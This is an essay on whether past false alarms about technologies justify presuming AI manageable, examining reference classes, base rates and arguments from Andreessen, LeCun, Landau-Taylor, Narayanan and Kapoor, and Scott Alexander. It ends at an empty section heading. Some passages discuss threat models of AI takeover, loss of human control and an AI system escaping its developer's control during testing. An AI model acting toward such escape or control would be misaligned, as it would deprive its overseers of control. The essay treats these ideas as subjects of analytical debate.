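# Do failed predictions of technological doom justify presuming that AI is manageable?

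## Default presumptions, base rates and reference classes

Some researchers, company heads and campaigners warn that artificial intelligence could kill everyone or permanently take control of the future away from humans. A common reply is that people have feared new technologies many times, that most of those fears came to little, and that AI should therefore be presumed manageable until somebody shows that it isn't. Whether that follows depends partly on what earlier generations feared and what then happened, and partly on how we should reason from old cases to a new one.

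Both questions arise from a remark by Sarah Guo, founder of the venture capital firm Conviction, on a panel in December 2024, DealBook Summit's *The A.I. Revolution* (2024), which the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose moderated. Guo said that talk of an AI apocalypse did not worry her because such fears were typical of the history of technology. At one time or another, she said, people had taken everything from trains to electricity for "the end of the world". The usual reply is that AI is not like trains. Some Victorian doctors feared that the speed and jolting of trains might drive passengers mad, but nobody in the railway age seems to have set out a way for trains to wipe out humanity. By contrast, some of the most highly cited AI researchers think that their own field could lead to extinction.

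Guo's remark is about the past. It supports a conclusion about AI only if AI belongs in a group with trains and electricity, and if belonging to that group settles what to think or do about AI before anyone has looked at AI itself.

### What a default is

A default presumption is the conclusion a person holds before hearing any argument about the particular case, and keeps unless enough evidence turns up against it. The phrase can mean a starting belief about how probable something is, formed before anyone examines the details. It can also mean a burden of proof, which sets which side has to make its case before anybody may act and how strong that case must be. People easily shift from one meaning to the other because "we presume that" can express both.

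The presumption of innocence in criminal law shows that a presumption can differ from a starting belief about what is probably true. In *Why Presuming Innocence is Not a Bayesian Prior*, the philosopher of science Larry Laudan (2013) argued that it should not be read as an instruction to think that the defendant probably didn't do it. He pointed out that American courts convict roughly 80% of the people who go to trial, and that none of the fifteen or so studies of wrongful conviction that he knew of found a rate above 5%. Taking both figures at face value, juries convict 80 out of 100 defendants, at most 4 of them wrongly, so at least 76 of the 100 are guilty, not counting any guilty defendants who are acquitted. A juror who wanted an accurate starting belief would therefore begin by thinking the defendant guilty.

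Laudan (2005), in *The Presumption of Innocence*, distinguishes a material reading of the presumption (about what the defendant did) from a probatory one (about what the prosecution has shown). On his account, jurors should not begin by believing that the defendant is innocent, but they don't need to believe the opposite either. Their verdict depends on whether the prosecution has proved guilt beyond reasonable doubt, and an acquittal leaves open what actually happened. A juror can't simply decide to believe in a stranger's innocence with no evidence either way, but she can honestly accept at the start that she has seen no proof of guilt. Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the US Supreme Court in *Bell v. Wolfish* (1979), likewise called the presumption a doctrine that "allocates the burden of proof in criminal trials". That case concerned, among other things, strip searches in a federal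 jail that held people awaiting trial, and a state would not normally treat people that way if it believed they were innocent.

One commenter on Laudan's post disagreed with part of this. The commenter was a Bayesian, someone who treats beliefs as probabilities and revises them as evidence arrives, and thought jurors might reasonably start from a low probability of guilt, since the evidence behind the indictment will be presented again in court and they shouldn't count it twice. But the commenter also wanted to separate the probability of guilt, which should depend on the evidence, from the burden of proof, which should depend on how much worse it is to convict the innocent than to free the guilty.

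The presumption that AI is manageable has the same ambiguity. It can be a starting belief, held before looking at the details, that a catastrophe from AI is improbable, or a burden of proof that lets developers carry on until critics demonstrate the danger. Neither implies the other. An aviation authority can expect a new airliner to be safe and still ground it until the manufacturer has shown that it is, and someone who thinks AI is quite dangerous may still hold that a government needs proof before it forbids anything. A history of false alarms is directly relevant to the starting belief, but it is relevant to the burden of proof only when combined with a view of how bad each kind of mistake would be.

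### Base rates and the outside view

The most respectable source for a starting belief is the frequency of an outcome in past cases, but people are bad at using such frequencies. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), now the standard reference, that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. Their best-known example is one of Kahneman's own failures.

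In *Beware the 'inside view'*, Kahneman recalls a team he put together in the 1970s to write a high-school textbook on judgment and decision making for the Israeli Ministry of Education. After about a year of work, he asked everyone to write down privately how long a finished draft would take, and all the answers fell between one and a half and two and a half years. He then asked the team's curriculum expert, Seymour Fox, how other teams had fared from the same point. Fox said that about 40% had never finished, and that he could think of none that had finished in under seven years or taken more than ten. He rated Kahneman's team somewhat below average. Fox had known all this when he wrote down his own estimate, which was as optimistic as everybody else's. The team carried on anyway and completed the book eight years later, but by then the ministry's enthusiasm had waned and nobody ever used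 it.

The other curriculum teams are a *reference class*, the set of past cases a forecaster uses to estimate how likely an outcome is in a new case. Fox's 40% is a *base rate*, the frequency of an outcome within that class. Forecasting from the base rate is called taking the *outside view*. The team had taken the inside view, extrapolating from its own plan and from the two chapters it had written, which were the easy ones. A run of divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic crises then delayed the book. Each was too unlikely to plan for, but a long project is likely to run into some trouble of this kind.

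Kahneman treated a base rate as a baseline prediction, the best guess for someone who knows only the category, to be adjusted for the details of the case. Asked the height of a woman in New York, one guesses the city's average for women; told that her son is the starting center of his school basketball team, one guesses higher. Kahneman also warned against making too much of his own story, since it was a fluke that the book took eight years, squarely within Fox's range, and the case for the outside view has to rest on general grounds. The outside view also requires that the reference class be "properly chosen".

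A little arithmetic shows how much hangs on the condition. Bayesians write the starting belief as odds and multiply by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the evidence would be if the outcome were coming than if it were not:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose two forecasters agree that the evidence in some case is ten times more likely if a disaster is coming than if it isn't, but they use different reference classes. The first forecaster's class had one disaster in a thousand cases, so the odds start at 1 to 999 and rise to 10 to 999, a probability of about 1%. The second's had one disaster in ten, so the odds start at 1 to 9 and rise to 10 to 9, a probability of about 53%.

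### One case, many classes

Choosing a reference class is hard because every case belongs to many classes, and the frequencies differ between them. In *The Logic of Chance*, John Venn supposed that nine in ten Englishmen suffer from living in Madeira, while nine in ten consumptives benefit from it. Both statistics may be accurate, but they support opposite advice for a consumptive Englishman. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist, but a narrower class contains fewer cases, and a class of only machines more capable than people would so far be empty. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that accounts of probability not based on frequencies face versions of the same problem, at least where they are informative enough to guide a decision. Statistical methods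 can reduce the problem for a forecaster who makes many predictions at once, but they cannot solve it for an individual case, according to *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (2025).

Estimates of extinction risk from AI vary enormously with the choice of reference class. Zach Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collected classes to which the arrival of superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's) might belong, and asked what each suggests about the chance of human extinction within fifty years. Threats with some existing estimate of their chance of ending humanity, such as asteroids, supernovae and biological weapons, gave an average of about 0.005%. Threatening past inventions gave about 4%, but that figure depends heavily on a statistical assumption because no invention has yet caused human extinction. The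 appearance of a newly capable species, judged by the share of other species that died out as a result, gave about 6.7%, more than a thousand times the first figure. These estimates are uncertain. Freitas-Groff calls the work a rough, non-academic exercise, and switching from a weighted arithmetic mean to a geometric one cuts the species figure to about 0.5%.

Two people can both claim the outside view and disagree completely because they chose different reference classes. *Inside/Outside View*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, credits the name for this, "reference class tennis", to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent voice among those who expect AI to end badly. According to the entry, such disputes have no resolution except "I'm taking my reference class and going home!" In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky complained that a fellow blogger wanted to dismiss the idea of an intelligence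 explosion, a runaway growth in machine intelligence, because it belonged with "beliefs in coming of a new world". In *The Outside View’s Domain*, he argued that the outside view works for predicting the delay of Kahneman's textbook because the same sorts of things delay other textbooks, and that nothing guarantees it will work where the underlying causes are very different. Freitas-Groff thinks the tennis objection is informative but not all that damning, because some classes are more plausible than others even when there are dozens, and comparing them shows which ones a person has to rely on to reach a high or low estimate.

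### The two presumptions about AI

Most of the argument about AI is between two classes, and each has a presumption attached.

The presumption of manageability is that people will bring AI under adequate control, as they did earlier powerful technologies. Under this presumption, anyone who expects a catastrophe needs to give specific evidence for it.

The rival presumption starts from past cases in which a more capable species or group came to control the fate of a less capable one. The usual example is humans and gorillas. On this view, humanity would be the weaker side if machines became more capable than people, so the burden of proof falls on anyone who expects humans to stay in charge.

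The technology writer Peter Leyden states the skeptics' default plainly in *The Actual Risks of Generative AI*. He writes that the risks "can be managed and almost certainly will be", and that humanity has gone through the same process with fire, electricity and the internet. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a more careful version in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They offer their thesis as a description of current AI, a prediction about its foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat it. The prediction is a starting belief, while the prescription concerns what people should do, so a reader can accept one and reject the other. They also object to treating AI as "akin to a separate species", and so reject the rival reference class.

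### Extinction, loss of control and lesser harm

Phrases like "doom" and "the end of the world" cover several outcomes that need separate names. Extinction means that no humans are left. Loss of control means that people are still alive but no longer decide how the future goes. It may be temporary, and only extinction and permanent loss of control count as existential catastrophes. Lesser harm is any harm short of an existential catastrophe, including terrible events such as large-scale fatal accidents or a war from which societies eventually recover.

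One person can reach very different estimates for these outcomes from the same set of cases. Freitas-Groff estimated an average probability of between 0.03% and 4% that AGI would cause extinction by 2070. The average estimate for the share of humanity's present resources that AGI would come to control was between 16% and 26%. Freitas-Groff places existential risk somewhere between the two ranges, because extinction leaves out cases where humanity survives without power, while AGI control of resources could in principle leave people better off.

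Much of the disagreement over precedents comes from substituting one of these outcomes for another. People feared lesser harms from railways, so the failure of those fears to come true is at best indirect evidence about a claim of extinction. Opponents of the skeptics make a similar substitution when they treat gorillas, which have lost control of their future but still exist, as a precedent for extinction. The word "manageable" is also imprecise. Leyden's essay describes an evening when participants voted on a dozen different risks, and it discusses human extinction along with the rest, so its single "almost certainly" applies to all of them. Someone could consistently accept that judgment for fraud, doubt it for loss of control and have no settled view about extinction.

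## The case for presuming AI manageable

People who presume that AI is manageable have at least four arguments. The most familiar is based on the many times the public has overrated the dangers of a new technology. The second is a historical account of why Western societies keep expecting technology to destroy them, whatever the real danger. The third is that institutions correct a technology's faults as it spreads, and the fourth is that they write bad rules when they panic. These arguments have different conclusions, and a person can accept one while rejecting the others.

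### Overrated dangers

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) claimed that every important new technology had set off a moral panic, "a social contagion" that persuades people the technology will destroy the world or society. His examples were electric lighting, cars, radio and the internet. He conceded that many technologies had done harm, and that a panic doesn't prove there is nothing to worry about. But he argued that panics inflate reasonable concerns until people can't deal with them sensibly.

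Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the same argument at a debate in Toronto later that month. According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*, the motion was that AI research and development poses an existential threat. Yoshua Bengio and Max Tegmark spoke for it, and LeCun and Melanie Mitchell against. LeCun recalled that Socrates had opposed writing because he thought it would ruin people's memories, and that the Catholic Church and the Ottoman Empire had resisted the printing press. Bengio replied that AI, unlike earlier technologies, could design improved copies of itself. LeCun answered that people had said the same about computers fifty years earlier, and cited the old worry that train passengers wouldn't be able to breathe at 50 km/h. The technology writer Daniel Jeffries has made the same kind of argument using coffee as his example.

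Andreessen and LeCun referred their audiences to the Pessimists Archive, a website that collects old newspaper cuttings warning of the evils of new inventions. Its operators think that looking back at old fears is the best cure for new ones. A guest essayist in the South African news site Daily Maverick found cuttings there about typewriters, radio, cars and air travel, and others about AI that went back to the 1950s. The site displays an endorsement from the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who wondered whether today's statements about human extinction would end up there too.

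The argument has three steps:

1. When a new technology appears, people usually overrate its dangers.
2. AI is a new technology.
3. People are therefore probably overrating the dangers of AI.

If the premises hold, we should lower our estimates of the risk from AI, but how much depends on how badly people overestimate dangers and on our initial estimates. If warnings typically overstate the chance of disaster tenfold, someone who had put the chance of extinction from AI at 30% would lower it to 3%, which hardly anybody would call manageable. We can't learn the real factor from the archive, because it collects warnings that look silly now and doesn't count the ones that proved accurate.

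The second premise, that AI is a new technology, is obviously true, but the inference works only if AI's dangers are of the same kind as those of radio and cars. Andreessen defends this by calling the idea that AI will decide to kill everyone "a profound category error". He argues that animals evolved to fight for survival, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people own, use and control. But the two sides disagree about whether people will keep control of AI, so he assumes what he needs to show. He also thinks AI may be the most important thing our civilization has ever created, probably more important than electricity and microchips, which makes it harder to expect its dangers to be no greater than those of earlier technologies.

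LeCun had a better reason for his confidence, which he explained to The Hub (2023) before the debate. He said making AI safe is an engineering problem, like making jet engines safe, which nobody could have done in 1930 because the engines didn't exist yet. Developers would start with systems much less intelligent than people, run them in a closed environment where they could switch them off, and improve them step by step. He argued that the machines would have no drive to dominate, because that drive comes from evolution in a social species, and orangutans don't have it. If safety turned out to be impossible, he said, people would abandon the technology, as they abandoned nuclear-powered cars in the 1950s.

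The jet engine argument differs from the one about writing and trains because the dangers of early jet engines were real, and engineers put enormous effort into removing them. LeCun was also confident about machines that nobody had built. He called the chatbots of 2023 "intrinsically unsafe" and bet that more controllable designs would replace them within five years. The bet runs until 2028, but people have not yet dropped the design he considered unsafe. In his keynote to the UN's Open Source Week, *On the importance of Open Source AI* (2026), he described AI built around large language models (the text-predicting programs behind chatbots) as a platform that many people already rely on.

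A more careful recent version of the argument relies on past predictions about AI itself, which are more relevant than those about coffee and trains. In Digital Watch's *Fireside Conversation* (February 2026), LeCun said that whenever scientists had found a new way to build intelligent machines, people had claimed that a computer would be the smartest entity on the planet within ten years, and that they had been wrong for seventy years. A commenter on the forum post *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk against LeCun and Mitchell?* wrote that past hype is only weak evidence against imminent danger, which seems fair. It also concerns only timing, and LeCun told the same audience that machines would at some point surpass human intelligence in every domain.

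### A century of predicted apocalypses

Ben Landau-Taylor, who studies society and industry, starts with a different question in *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, April 2026). He asks why so many people, at almost any time in living memory, have believed that technology was about to destroy civilization. He says early on that each prediction has its own reasoning and deserves its own evaluation, but he is looking for a common cause of these beliefs.

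If such fears were a natural reaction to powerful machines, they should have begun with the first ones. Landau-Taylor finds no such fears in the early Industrial Revolution. Benjamin Franklin watched the first hot-air balloons, realised that air power would transform war, and hoped it would convince sovereigns of the folly of fighting. Landau-Taylor also finds no such popular fears after the 1860s, when trains, electric light and mass production entered ordinary city life. Intellectuals did worry that coal would run out and that industrial civilization would end with it, but the public took almost no notice. Earlier Christian movements had expected the world to end, but they expected Christ to end it and a permanent utopia to follow.

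This chronology conflicts with what other skeptics have said. Andreessen claims that electric lighting convinced people that the world or society was finished, and Sarah Guo made a similar claim about trains and electricity. If Landau-Taylor is right, the Victorians had many worries about their machines but didn't commonly fear that they would end civilization.

On his account, the first such fear to spread widely followed the First World War, when writers and politicians across the West came to think that ever stronger weapons would destroy civilization. Most didn't name a particular weapon, but some did. In a parliamentary debate in 1932, Clement Attlee, a future prime minister, argued for international control of civil aviation because he thought unrestrained air warfare would wipe out civilization. The same fear helped produce the League of Nations and a naval treaty that limited the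 building of warships.

Civilization survived the Second World War. Landau-Taylor reckons that the war killed around 7% of Europe's population, about the same share as the Thirty Years' War in the seventeenth century, and that tanks, aircraft and other new weapons probably accounted for less than a tenth of the deaths. Most people still thought civilization had narrowly escaped, and from then on they expected some specific technology to end it within their lifetimes. They first feared nuclear explosions, then radioactive fallout, overpopulation, exhausted resources and pollution, nuclear winter, global warming and, since ChatGPT appeared in 2022, AI. Each prediction came with calls for world government.

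Some candidates for technological doom, such as engineered pandemics and self-replicating nanomachines, never caught on with the public. Landau-Taylor thinks this was because they fitted less well with the idea of an industrial civilization destroyed by its own hubris, and because the most capable activists had chosen other causes. Those that did catch on went through similar stages. First, intellectuals described something that would destroy civilization if it went far enough, usually reasoning soundly from clear assumptions. Some of them then described vividly how it could happen within a decade or two, with looser assumptions but careful caveats. Activists, journalists and novelists repeated these scenarios without the caveats. The public waited twenty or thirty years and then lost interest, usually without anyone having refuted the original argument.

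His case comes to this:

1. Since the First World War, one popular prediction of technological apocalypse has followed another through much the same social process.
2. That process can run whether or not the technology could really destroy civilization.
3. The fear of AI has reached the public through the same process.
4. The popularity of the fear, and the eminence of the people who share it, therefore tell us little about whether it is justified.

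The conclusion is about how much weight warnings deserve as evidence, which the odds formula can show. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a popular alarm arises over 90% of the technologies that could end civilization and 60% of those that couldn't. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, so the alarm raises a person's estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 1% to only about 1.5%. It gives no reason to lower the estimate, and anyone who thinks the technical arguments alone justify a much higher figure can keep it.

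To lower it, Landau-Taylor would need an argument about AI itself, and he has part of one. He accuses those he calls AI doomers of leaping from the claim that a catastrophe is possible to the claim that it is near. In her long 2020 analysis of when transformative AI would arrive, for instance, the researcher Ajeya Cotra said she had assumed a "relatively unrealistic path" because it was simpler to analyse. The scenario *AI 2027* needed an added note to explain that 2027 was only its team's most likely single year for human-level AI and that their median dates ranged from 2028 to 2032. Landau-Taylor considers surveys of researchers' expectations uninformative for an event of this kind.

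These criticisms of the forecasts are fair, but a worthless forecast can't show whether the danger is close or distant. Landau-Taylor accepts that technology's power to destroy keeps growing, and that this leaves open whether to fear an apocalypse in five years or five hundred. He says that the technology of 2026 does not seem especially close to causing one, but he doesn't support this by examining what current AI systems can do. His final advice is to judge each prediction on its technical merits and to require an argument with no steps missing, which is a high standard of proof but weaker than a presumption that AI is safe.

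James A. Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, is much less cautious in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*. He takes it as settled that people who warn of an existential threat from AI are wrong, and asks only why they do it. He attributes their warnings to the lasting influence of nuclear war, a loss of faith in democracies' ability to manage change, and an internet that rewards frightening stories. He calls AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong, including a 1964 forecast of an age of famine and a 2019 warning that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions. He contrasts the pandemic warning with seven million deaths from Covid-19, though estimates of excess deaths are far higher. He also writes that nuclear war posed a real existential threat, which governments reduced by dismantling weapons, so by his own account at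 least one of the great technological fears of the last century was justified.

Explaining why people hold a belief doesn't show that the belief is false, and both sides can offer such explanations. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply to the skeptics, suggests that one of their best-known essays stays popular mainly because people would like it to be true.

Tyler Austin Harper, who studies the history of Western fears about human extinction, adds a good deal of evidence for the pattern in *The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule* (2024), but draws a different lesson from it. In 1924 Winston Churchill warned in his essay "Shall We All Commit Suicide?" that humanity now had the tools for its own extermination. A year later the biologist J. B. S. Haldane wrote that if people learned to use the forces inside the atom, he knew of nothing short of divine intervention that would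 save them. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, in which robots wipe out humanity, opened in Tokyo in 1923 and so alarmed a Japanese biology professor named Makoto Nishimura that he set out to build benevolent robots.

Harper suggests seeing such episodes as elite panics, fears that prominent people create and spread when their society is changing. But he thinks some of them, including the nuclear scares of the Cold War, were well founded. He concludes that people should worry without panicking, and wants ambitious government programmes and international cooperation on AI. He also credits action for part of the good outcome. Less than a year after Churchill's essay, governments signed the Geneva Protocol against chemical and biological weapons, and armies did not use chemical weapons on Europe's battlefields in the next war. A reader can therefore accept Harper's history of recurring panic without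 presuming that AI will be manageable.

### Correction as a technology spreads

Landau-Taylor's treatment of pollution suggests another argument, since pollution was a real problem and institutions dealt with it. The industrial world survived smog and filthy rivers, he says, because engineers developed scrubbers, incinerators and lined landfills, and most wealthy countries made industry adopt such improvements during the 1970s.

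Narayanan and Kapoor have developed this argument furthest, in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. They published a companion guide in September 2025 and are writing a book based on these ideas.

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay distinguishes three stages that people often run together. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns the methods into products, such as a code editor with AI built in. In diffusion, people and organisations adopt the products and slowly change how they work. Narayanan's slides on the essay stress the large gap between models and products. A model can do very well in tests without anyone having made something useful with it. Diffusion is slower still. In safety-critical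 work, according to the essay, adoption trails technical capability by decades because organisations and regulators limit its speed.

Put as an argument for manageability, the reasoning is roughly this:

1. The large effects of a technology, good and bad, come when people and organisations put it to use.
2. Where mistakes are costly, that takes decades.
3. During those decades people notice the technology's faults and correct them.
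4. AI will spread in the same way as earlier general-purpose technologies.
5. People will therefore have the time and the means to bring AI under adequate control.

None of these steps relies on failed predictions of doom. The comparison with electricity concerns how fast people adopted it and how they adjusted, and it would hold even if every early warning about electricity had been accurate. Someone who found the Pessimists Archive worthless as evidence could therefore still accept the whole argument.

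The conclusion that AI is manageable also allows for a good deal of harm. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Narayanan and Kapoor discuss accidents, arms races, misuse and misalignment (AI systems that pursue goals their makers didn't intend). Their general answer to catastrophic risk is resilience, a society's ability to absorb harm and recover from it. Andreessen's argument, by contrast, gives readers no reason to prepare for anything in particular.

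This argument depends heavily on its first premise. A system that escaped its developer's control during testing could do damage before any hospital or bank had adopted it, and slow diffusion wouldn't protect anyone. Narayanan and Kapoor's answer, which doesn't rest on the history of diffusion, is that superintelligence as people usually conceive of it is an incoherent idea. Their view would rule out the most frightening version of this case, but if it is wrong, an argument about how institutions absorbed electricity has little bearing on that version.

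A historical objection to the third premise is that correction can come very late. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* describes the three decades or so before the 1840s, when productivity and profits in Britain rose but workers' wages and living standards did not. Industrialisation eventually made those workers' descendants far richer, but many of the workers never saw the benefit. The article's main claim is that opponents of a new technology have rarely stopped it. Skeptics sometimes also cite that record, but it shows only that the technologies spread, and harmful technologies can spread too.

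Unlike the first two arguments, this one yields testable predictions. *Grounded Scaling*, a June 2026 paper on AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks), expects agents' success to rise sharply once their working environments pass a certain threshold in how well they can verify results. The paper infers from Narayanan and Kapoor's position that improvement would instead be gradual. Its authors promise to retract their claim if the data show a smooth curve. The test covers performance and adoption, so even a clear result would leave open the question of whether AI can be controlled. Still, no one has proposed as good a test for the claim that people always panic.

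LeCun took a similar view of the pace at the event in February 2026. He said that there would be no moment when someone discovered the secret of human-level intelligence, and that economists who study technological revolutions expected AI to add about 0.6% a year to productivity. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, likewise object to writers who imagine AGI dissolving existing institutions, and they quote Andreessen as one of them. So the people who presume that AI is manageable disagree about whether it will change everything quickly or spread slowly through existing institutions, which would have decades to adjust only if the change is slow.

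### Panics and bad rules

The last argument, about what governments should do, comes from Patrick Grady and Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. Their *Tech Panics, Generative AI, and the Need for Regulatory Caution* (2023) describes a "tech panic cycle". At first people take little notice of a new technology's risks. They then grow alarmed as critics and the press spread frightening claims, calm down as they become familiar with the technology, and move on. Grady and Castro trace this cycle in the printing press, the phonograph and early cinema. In 2023 they judged that the panic over generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, was entering its most volatile stage, and they advised policymakers to pause rules aimed at it.

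The steps are as follows:

1. Public fear of a new technology rises, peaks and fades as people get used to it.
2. Rules that governments write near the peak reflect the fear more than the danger, and do more harm than good.
3. Fear of AI is at or near its peak.
4. Governments should therefore hold back from rules aimed at AI.

Skeptics mostly offer support for the second step. Andreessen borrows an economists' story about Prohibition in the United States, in which sincere Baptists campaigned for the ban on alcohol and bootleggers made a fortune from it. He expects the same from AI rules, with sincere believers in doom providing cover for company heads who want protection from competitors. He cites the banking reform that followed the 2008 crisis, after which the "too big to fail" banks grew even larger. Lewis thinks that the dozens of existing norms for responsible AI are unnecessary at best,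 and that turning them into law would hurt the less well-off more than elites.

LeCun has made the most pointed recent version of this argument. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he accused companies like Anthropic of lobbying to make open-source AI (models that anyone may download and alter) effectively illegal, and compared this with the Church's resistance to the printing press. In his UN keynote, *On the importance of Open Source AI*, he said the dangers used to justify restrictions, such as cyberattacks and recipes for biological weapons, were "very widely overstated". He didn't say how he had reached that judgment. He spent more time on the harm he thinks restrictions would do by leaving a handful of American and Chinese companies in control of most people's information. That harm would be real even if the dangers were as bad as critics say, so his version is stronger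 than a general complaint about panics. But it doesn't show how much harm unrestricted open-source AI could do.

The cycle gives policymakers little help with timing. In 2023, Grady and Castro placed AI close to the peak. Three years later, Landau-Taylor wrote that popular fear of an AI apocalypse had only recently become mainstream and that nobody yet knew how far it would spread. During a panic, legislators can't tell whether it is about to fade, and if the danger is real, it may not fade at all.

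Alarm has also led to rules that the skeptics seem to approve of. Landau-Taylor, for example, cites the pollution controls of the 1970s as a case of industrial society solving a problem. The policy argument therefore needs evidence about which rules fail and why, not just evidence that they followed a scare. A reviewer in Jotwell also notes that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes, misinformation and lost jobs.

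### Which argument is strongest

The adaptation argument is the strongest of the four for expecting AI to be manageable. It describes a process by which people would bring AI under control, and it doesn't depend on anyone's choice of foolish quotations. Critics can also challenge it on specific grounds, by looking for faster adoption than expected, harm that comes before adoption, or damage that nobody can repair. It makes a fairly good case that people will eventually cope with fraud, accidents and disruption at work, but a much weaker case that they will avoid extinction or a permanent loss of control, since people can't learn from a failure that leaves them unable to respond.

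Landau-Taylor's argument is the most careful of the other three. It gives a good reason not to treat public fear or famous signatures as proof, but it does not settle the technical question. The overestimation argument, at least in the version that relies on the examples of coffee and trains, offers little beyond general advice to discount predictions of doom. The policy argument could be right even if AI is dangerous, because a bad rule might make matters worse. Some rules impose little burden, however, so the argument could be wrong even if AI is fairly safe.

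The adaptation argument also conflicts with the policy argument, though many skeptics use both. Factories cleaned up in the 1970s partly because governments required it, and jet engines became safe because people put enormous resources into their safety. If institutions correct a technology only when enough people take its dangers seriously, then advice to disregard the alarm and postpone the rules could weaken the correction that the adaptation argument relies on. This problem applies to Andreessen and Lewis, who dismiss the existential warnings outright, but Narayanan and Kapoor mostly avoid it because they ask governments to work on resilience and on reducing uncertainty about AI.

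## Whether false alarms about other technologies are evidence about AI

Opponents of the overestimation argument often accept that people once worried needlessly about coffee and trains, but deny that anything follows about AI. Some think a false alarm about one thing is irrelevant to another. Others object to how skeptics chose their examples, which is the better objection because it also suggests how a skeptic could answer it.

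### Scott Alexander on coffee

In 2024 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander read a social-media thread that described old fears of coffee and concluded that AI would turn out to be safe too. He wrote an essay trying to work out how anyone could find this convincing. He thought it resembled arguing that because a foolish person once wrongly believed halibut weren't fish, AI must be a kind of fish.

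Alexander begins with general principles that the coffee story might illustrate. One is that most technologies don't go wrong, but people make the same argument with overpopulation and global cooling, which aren't technologies. Another is that prophecies of doom have a terrible record because the world has never ended. But many of the failed warnings predicted mass death, which does happen, and Alexander cites the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS as prophecies that came true. These are odd examples, since it is hard to think of anyone who forecast the Black Death or AIDS well in advance. They show that mass death occurs, but not that people can predict it.

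He then asked whether coffee might serve as an existence proof, a single case showing that it is possible for people to be alarmed about nothing. Such a case refutes anyone who is absolutely certain that AI is dangerous, but few people are, and it should make everyone else only slightly more humble. Meeting a past lottery winner similarly shows that winning is possible but gives no reason to expect to win.

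Alexander admitted that he had once liked an argument of the same form from his own side. The AI researcher Stuart Russell had noted that the physicist Ernest Rutherford declared nuclear chain reactions impossible less than twenty-four hours before Leo Szilard discovered how to produce one. Alexander took this as a useful warning against being too sure that superintelligent AI is impossible. Put less kindly, the argument is that people were wrong to call one thing impossible, so they may be wrong about another. But people have also called perpetual motion machines impossible, and they were right. Russell's story still has one advantage over the coffee story because its conclusion is more modest. A single case can show that confident experts make mistakes, but it can't show that a new technology is probably safe.

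The coffee example may instead remind readers of other panics they already know about, such as those over marijuana and violent video games. But readers could just as easily remember tobacco and leaded petrol, which people worried about too little. Before using either set of examples as a rule of thumb, someone would have to show which kind of mistake is more common. Alexander thought that nobody had done this and that it might be impossible. He also conceded that insisting on it would eliminate more than 90% of ordinary argument.

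On the reading most favourable to the skeptics, the coffee example is one piece of evidence among many. Similarly, someone who says that Russia will win its war in Ukraine because it has good tanks hasn't proved the point, but may have given some evidence for it. The strength of that evidence depends on how the speaker found it. Suppose that a hundred aspects of a war matter as much as tanks. Two fairly well matched armies will each be ahead on some of them, so a person looking for Russian advantages was bound to find one, and the tanks are almost no evidence that Russia will win. If the person had picked an aspect at random and Russia had been ahead on it, that would be slight evidence that Russia will win.

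Whether a false alarm is evidence about how often alarms are false depends on how it was chosen. Suppose that 90% of alarms about new technologies were false according to one account of history, and only 30% according to another. A randomly drawn alarm is three times as likely to be false under the first account, so if it proves false, the odds in favour of that account triple. But someone who searches for a false alarm will find one under either account, so finding it leaves the odds unchanged.

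Alexander thought that even a single fairly chosen case would be weak evidence, given how much other evidence we have about whether things are dangerous. That seems right, but skeptics have long lists of false alarms, and his point isn't enough to dismiss those. Coffee may not belong on the lists, though. According to the thread, kings and queens feared that coffee houses would breed revolution, and Alexander notes that coffee houses did contribute to the Glorious Revolution and the French Revolution.

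### Examples chosen because they proved safe

The longer lists have a different fault, which is that they leave out warnings that proved right. Andreessen and LeCun used fire, writing, printing, trains and computers as examples, all of which people now regard as acceptably safe. Their lists don't include airships, which can't illustrate needless worry because the people who warned that they were too dangerous for mass transport were right. Certain pesticides and food additives are missing for the same reason.

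Critics call this survivorship bias, the mistake of treating the members of a group that passed some filter as if they were the whole group. For instance, a medical treatment can look better than it is if the statistics leave out the weakest patients, who died before receiving it. Here the group is old technologies, and the filter is that they turned out to be safe. With that filter stated, the first step of the overestimation argument is only that people usually overrate the dangers of technologies that turn out to be safe.

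The conclusion about AI no longer follows. A skeptic could repair the argument by adding that AI will turn out to be safe, but that is the point in dispute. The new first step is also nearly true by definition, because any serious fear of a safe technology overrates its danger. Someone could use the same method just as well to argue from a list of airships and harmful pesticides that AI is probably unsafe.

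This objection removes the support for the claim that people overrate the dangers of most new technologies, but it doesn't show that the claim is false. People may well do so, including for many technologies that nobody has put on a list. The skeptic's best reply is to admit that the usual examples are hand-picked and predict that a list compiled without regard to outcomes would still consist mostly of false alarms. Critics have answered that if most inventions were safe from the start, it would be hard to explain why regulators exist. This answer is weak because a society that panicked easily would also create regulators.

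Skeptics could also say that existing laws will keep AI safe. Some clearly apply, such as rules requiring lenders to explain why they refused credit, whether a person or an algorithm made the decision. But this is an argument about AI and the law, and it would be just as strong if there had never been a false alarm about another technology.

### Counting alarms fairly

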